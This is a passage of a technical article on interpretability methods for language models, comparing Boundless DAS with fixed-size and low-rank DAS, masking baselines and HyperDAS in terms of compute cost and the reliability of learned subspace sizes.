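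Limiting how many dimensions training swaps doesn't limit where it can search for them. Tanyel and Ayvaz calculate the effect of confining a single direction to an eight-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional vector. The subspace contains the direction along which the inputs change the vector, plus seven random ones. At an angle of 80 degrees, the largest possible effect falls from 3.38 to 1.03 times the effect of swapping the whole vector. When Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS on Alpaca, the rotation could draw on all 4,096 dimensions, so the method would lack this protection even if only one dimension remained in the block.

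## When is a learned boundary worth using?

Boundless DAS saves the most work when a researcher searches many sites in a model for variables of unknown size. At a single site, a short sweep over fixed sizes takes more computing time but gives more information about the variable's size. For comparing algorithms, two or three fixed sizes are usually enough.

### What the claimed saving assumes

Wu and colleagues give the number of training runs as $O(n \times m)$ for standard DAS and $O(m)$ for Boundless DAS, where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $m$ is the number of variables. Doubling the length of the hidden vector therefore doubles the number of runs only for standard DAS. For one variable in Alpaca, standard DAS would need a run for each of the 4,095 possible subspace sizes, while Boundless DAS needs one run in total.

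| Search for one variable at one site in Alpaca | Runs | Trained matrix entries, all runs together | GPU-hours at 1.5 per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundless DAS | 1 | 16.8 million | 1.5 |
| Standard DAS, 64 dimensions | 1 | 0.26 million | 1.5 |
| Standard DAS, sizes 1, 2, 4 and so on to 1,024 | 11 | 8.4 million | 16.5 |
| Standard DAS, every size from 1 to 4,095 | 4,095 | 34 billion | 6,143 |

The table uses 1.5 hours for each standard DAS run, the time a Boundless DAS run took in the Alpaca experiment. This probably slightly overstates how long the smaller runs would take. Even so, trying every size at one site would take more GPU time than the whole Alpaca experiment.

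A sweep over fixed sizes can double the size at each step instead of trying every one. If a variable needs $p$ dimensions and other content needs $q$, a perfect block exists at every size from $p$ to $d - q$. There is a power of two between $p$ and $2p$, so the doubling sweep finds a size that works whenever $d - q$ is at least $2p$. For a variable that needs 300 of 4,096 dimensions, this can fail only if the other content needs more than 3,496. The realistic comparison is therefore between one run with a learned boundary and about 11 with a sweep.

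The 11 runs train half as many matrix entries as the single run of Boundless DAS because a fixed size doesn't require a full rotation. In the standard edit, $h_b + R^{\top} D_k R\,(h_s - h_b)$, the matrix $D_k$ discards every row of $R$ after the $k$-th. We can therefore train those $k$ rows alone. With the rows as the columns of a $d \times k$ matrix $Q$, the edit becomes

$$h^{*} = h_b + Q\,Q^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

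Mueller and colleagues train DAS in this low-rank form. In Wu and colleagues' setup, Boundless DAS has to train all 4,096 rows because the boundary could move to any of them.

Fewer entries save memory but little time, because every update runs the language model on both the base and the source, whatever the size of the block. For 64 pairs of 80-token prompts, this takes roughly $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ operations in a model with seven billion parameters. Keeping the full rotation orthogonal requires a matrix exponential, which involves many products of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Each product takes $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ operations, so a hundred of them would add only about a tenth to the total. The sweep is therefore likely to take about ten times as long as one run of Boundless DAS.

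The memory saving matters more in wider models. Wu and colleagues consider Bloom-176B, whose hidden vectors have 14,336 coordinates. A full rotation has 205 million entries, 12 times as many as in Alpaca. They expect a full rotation to work if the model is split across several GPUs and the rotation has its own. With 64 dimensions, the low-rank form needs 0.9 million entries. It would also let the ten-token alignment in Alpaca, which was too large for them, fit in memory, with 2.6 million entries instead of 1.6 billion.

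The claimed saving also assumes that one run of Boundless DAS is enough to determine the size. A careful measurement would vary both the seed and the penalty, and trying three seeds at each of three penalties takes nine runs.

The formula $O(n \times m)$ applies when we search for each of several variables separately. If we align three variables together and allow 11 sizes for each, there are 1,331 combinations. Separate learned boundaries could replace all of these with a single run, which is the strongest argument for the method in terms of compute. The Alpaca experiments didn't use this advantage because they gave the variables equal widths.

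### Three explanations for a wrong pronoun

The June 2026 pronoun study by Trinley and colleagues shows how researchers use Boundless DAS in practice. A typical prompt refers to a technician as "they" and a customer as "she", and the model has to fill in the technician's pronoun in a later sentence. The sentence about the customer lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 83% to 51%, and that of Gemma-2-9B from 94% to 80%.

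The researchers tested three mechanisms. Under group binding, the model retrieves the technician together with the stated pronoun and answers "they". Under recency, it repeats the last pronoun and answers "she". Under stereotype, it answers "he", the pronoun it associates with technicians. These answers differ, so a swap can show which mechanism a block carries.

They trained Boundless DAS at every second layer of six models, always on the last token of the prompt, and chose the layer with the highest IIA for each mechanism. They then retrained it at those layers on three datasets of 14,400 examples. In each dataset, two mechanisms give the same pronoun for the source, which isolates the third. The table gives the best IIA from the layer search, followed by the IIA on the dataset that isolates the mechanism. Random guessing among three pronouns scores about 0.33.

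| Model | Group binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78, then 0.75 | 0.78, then 0.80 | 0.74, then 0.58 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.78, then 0.79 | 0.78, then 0.89 | 0.60, then 0.38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.94, then 0.75 | 0.64, then 0.84 | 0.67, then 0.69 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.62, then 0.76 | 0.72, then 0.78 | 0.76, then 0.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00, then 0.52 | 1.00, then 0.70 | 0.90, then 0.60 |
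| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74, then 0.93 | 0.76, then 0.87 | 0.84, then 0.95 |

Gemma-2-9B has the best scores in the layer search and some of the worst on the isolating datasets. The search used mixed data, on which two mechanisms often predict the same pronoun, so a block could score well for a mechanism it doesn't encode. The search scores also seem to come from few examples. Outside OLMo-2-7B, they are all multiples of 0.02, as they would be with 50 test examples. With 50 examples, a score of 0.78 would have a standard error of about six percentage points.

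A high IIA for each mechanism doesn't show that the three blocks are different. If they are, each rotation should outscore the other two on the dataset that isolates its own mechanism. In the test with frozen rotations from the section on compactness, the recency rotation did so in all six models, the stereotype rotation in four, and the group-binding rotation in none. This supports a separate subspace only for recency.

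The training may not have worked reliably. In Gemma-2-9B, the frozen recency rotation scored 0.99 on the recency data, while training directly on that data had reached only 0.70. Either the two tests use different criteria for a hit, or the second training run failed to find a good rotation that the first had found.

The paper doesn't report the learned widths. Its appendix gives cross-entropy as the objective and names no width penalty, and without one the boundary can stop almost anywhere among idle dimensions. The widths matter because two subspaces with $k_1$ and $k_2$ dimensions in a $d$-dimensional space must share at least $k_1 + k_2 - d$ dimensions. In a vector of 4,096 coordinates, two blocks of 2,500 dimensions would share at least 904, even if the model encoded the two variables entirely separately. The group-binding and stereotype blocks could overlap for this reason alone.

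None of the study's conclusions depends on a learned size, so it could have used standard DAS with a fixed block of perhaps 64 dimensions to answer the same questions. This would also have limited the forced overlap. The main result, that the three mechanisms together account for 91% to 99.5% of the models' behaviour, comes from swapping the whole hidden vector, without using the trained rotations. These percentages measure how similar the predicted and actual pronoun probabilities are.

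The study's experiments took about 150 GPU-hours in total. Trying 11 sizes at every layer would have multiplied the compute needed for the layer search, so the learned boundary was a reasonable way to avoid choosing a size. For the models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, Trinley and colleagues considered even a layer search with Boundless DAS too compute-intensive, so they swapped whole vectors instead.

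### Learning which features to swap

A simpler approach than Boundless DAS keeps a fixed set of features and learns an on/off switch for each one. Mueller and colleagues include this method in their benchmark and call it desiderata-based masking. Training adjusts a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature, using the same cross-entropy loss as DAS. The number of features left on at the end is the size, so the researcher doesn't have to choose it.

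The simplest mask selects individual neurons, so a vector of 4,096 coordinates needs only 4,096 trained weights, compared with 16.8 million for a full rotation. But this mask can't select a direction that lies between neurons, so it can't copy exactly one bit in the two-neuron AND network from the first section.

We can also put the mask on principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the hidden vectors vary most. This works if the variable lies along a few of them. It doesn't help in the AND network, because two independent fair bits vary equally, so the hidden vectors have the same spread in every direction and no component stands out. A third option is to put the mask on features from a sparse autoencoder. Because an autoencoder reproduces the hidden vector imperfectly, the edit has to add back the reconstruction error.

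The benchmark compares these masks with low-rank DAS and with a swap of the whole vector. The table shows IIA in percent for Llama-3.1-8B at the best layer, with the average over layers in parentheses.

| Variable | DAS | Mask on neurons | Mask on principal components | Mask on autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry in two-digit addition | 65 (54) | 58 (47) | 56 (37) | 55 (38) | 45 (35) |
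| Position of the right answer, science questions | 84 (74) | 82 (69) | 83 (72) | 67 (55) | 72 (47) |
| Position of the right answer, questions about colours | 91 (77) | 73 (66) | 74 (53) | 65 (58) | 68 (46) |
| A city's continent | 83 (75) | 80 (68) | 74 (62) | 72 (64) | 62 (53) |
| A city's country | 64 (58) | 59 (53) | 54 (48) | 57 (50) | 53 (47) |
| A city's language | 70 (63) | 64 (58) | 57 (53) | 57 (55) | 57 (47) |

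DAS leads in every row, so learning the directions helps. At the best layer, it beats the mask on neurons by two to seven points, except on the colour questions, where it leads by 18. A mask on neurons is therefore a good baseline that takes little compute. Autoencoder features usually do worse than neurons, although they take far more training to produce.

DAS doesn't score highest on every test in the benchmark. For the carry in Gemma-2-2B, it scored 35% at the best layer, the same as the whole-vector swap, while the three masks scored 43% or 44%. Mueller and colleagues regard all the Gemma results for this variable as chance, partly because the model processes numbers digit by digit. They also didn't tune any of the methods exhaustively, so small gaps may not hold up with more tuning.

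The benchmark didn't test Boundless DAS, so it doesn't directly compare a learned boundary with a mask. But DAS with hand-chosen sizes scored higher than masks with learned sizes, so the directions matter more than a learned size for reaching a high IIA.

A mask's size is no more reliable as a measurement than an unpenalised boundary. Mueller and colleagues trained their masks without any penalty on the number of features, so keeping a feature that had no effect did not raise the training loss. Another method in the benchmark, which learns which connections in a network to keep, does have such a penalty, and they used validation data to choose its weight from six values between $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-7}$. The same procedure could suit Boundless DAS, whose penalty weight has not yet been tuned in a comparable way.

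### Searching for the place instead of the size

A researcher who doesn't know a variable's size usually doesn't know its location either. Testing ten candidate token positions takes ten times as many DAS runs as testing one, even with a learned boundary. *HyperDAS* (2025) automates the search for positions by training a hypernetwork, a network that produces the settings for another procedure. Given a concept such as a person's birth year, the hypernetwork selects the token positions that hold the concept and constructs the features to swap there.

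*HyperDAS* reports the best results as of March 2025 on RAVEL, the benchmark behind the city attributes in the table above, using Llama3-8B. Any trained swap could supply information that the model itself doesn't use. The flexibility of HyperDAS increases this risk because a hypernetwork that knows the concept could supply the information itself, and the paper describes several design choices meant to prevent this. A learned boundary adds much less flexibility, since it has one trained number per edge.

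### When the size isn't the problem

A researcher may respond to an imperfect IIA by looking for a better block size when the problem is the algorithm under test. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. They trained a GPT-2 model to evaluate a logical formula that is true if $o_3$ is true or if $o_1$ and $o_2$ are both true. They aligned the formula's final truth value with a single dimension, and the IIA at one site in layer 7 was about 0.78.

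Sorting the inputs by which pairs could be swapped successfully showed that this site holds only $o_3$, so a wider block wouldn't help. The swap works among inputs where $o_1$ and $o_2$ aren't both true, because the formula then reduces to $o_3$.

We can check that this accounts for the score. Suppose the swap copies $o_3$ and leaves the rest of the base alone, and the three conditions are independent and each true half the time. If the source's $o_3$ is true, the network and the algorithm both answer "true". If it is false, they agree only when "$o_1$ and $o_2$" has the same value on the base and the source, which happens with probability $(1/4)^2 + (3/4)^2 = 0.625$. The expected IIA is

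$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.625 = 0.81,$$

close to the observed 0.78. No block size would raise it much, because the missing information isn't at that site yet. Li and colleagues went on to split the variable in two, and found the other part at a later token.

They describe Boundless DAS as the more scalable method but used fixed sizes throughout. For the logical variables, which have two values, they trained one dimension. In a second experiment, on the language spoken in a city, they tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions at widely spaced layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then concentrated on the promising region, which led them to layer 14.

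Their loss for the second experiment is another way to keep unwanted content out of a block. One term rewards swaps that change the city's language, and another penalises swaps that change its country, continent, time zone or coordinates. Unlike a width penalty, the second term penalises only side effects, so it helps isolate the variable but doesn't remove dimensions that have no effect.

This loss didn't produce a good alignment either, and IIA on new pairs was only 14.3%. Sorting the inputs again showed that this was because swaps mostly failed between languages, though they worked about 98% of the time among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Learning a width would have given a precise size for a block that didn't encode the variable.

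### Matching the method to the aim

Whole-vector swaps are a sensible first way to look for a site because they need no training. They don't suit tasks like the price task, where the predicted answer can differ from the source input's answer, so each site there needs a trained swap. Searching 100 sites with Boundless DAS would take about 150 GPU-hours at the Alpaca rate, while training 11 fixed sizes at every site would take about 1,650. Training one fixed size at every site would take no longer than Boundless DAS, and trying the other ten sizes only at the best site would bring the total to about 165 hours.

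For this first pass, the choice between a fixed block size and a learned one depends on which error is worse. A fixed block can be too small for the variable, while a learned block can collapse to zero dimensions before the rotation has aligned with the variable. If the variable could occupy anywhere from one dimension to several hundred, the learned boundary is the better choice, provided that a few collapsed sites are rerun with a fixed size.

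Fixed subspace sizes are better for comparing algorithms. Boundless DAS may give one algorithm 40 dimensions and another 400, and we can't tell whether the gap in IIA comes from the algorithms or from the sizes. Testing every algorithm at the same two or three sizes avoids this, and the ranking usually doesn't depend on the exact sizes. A learned boundary is more useful when one algorithm has several variables that probably differ in size, as long as each variable has its own boundary.

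Low-rank DAS is a more direct way to measure a variable's size than a learned boundary. The researcher can train one large block, such as 1,024 dimensions, as a reference for the best IIA, then try 1, 2, 4 and so on until the score comes within noise of the reference. Including the reference run, a variable that needs two dimensions takes three runs to measure and one that needs 300 takes 11, not counting repeats with other seeds. The result is a range, such as "more than 256 and at most 512", but both ends are sizes that were tested.

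Boundless DAS can still provide a starting point for such a measurement, and limiting the number of directions it trains reduces the computation. If the boundary moves over 128 trained directions, as in the Pythia study, instead of 4,096, the matrix for Alpaca has 0.5 million entries instead of 16.8 million. A learned width close to 128 would mean that the limit was too low. If the width is smaller and IIA is high, the sweep can start at that width and test smaller ones.
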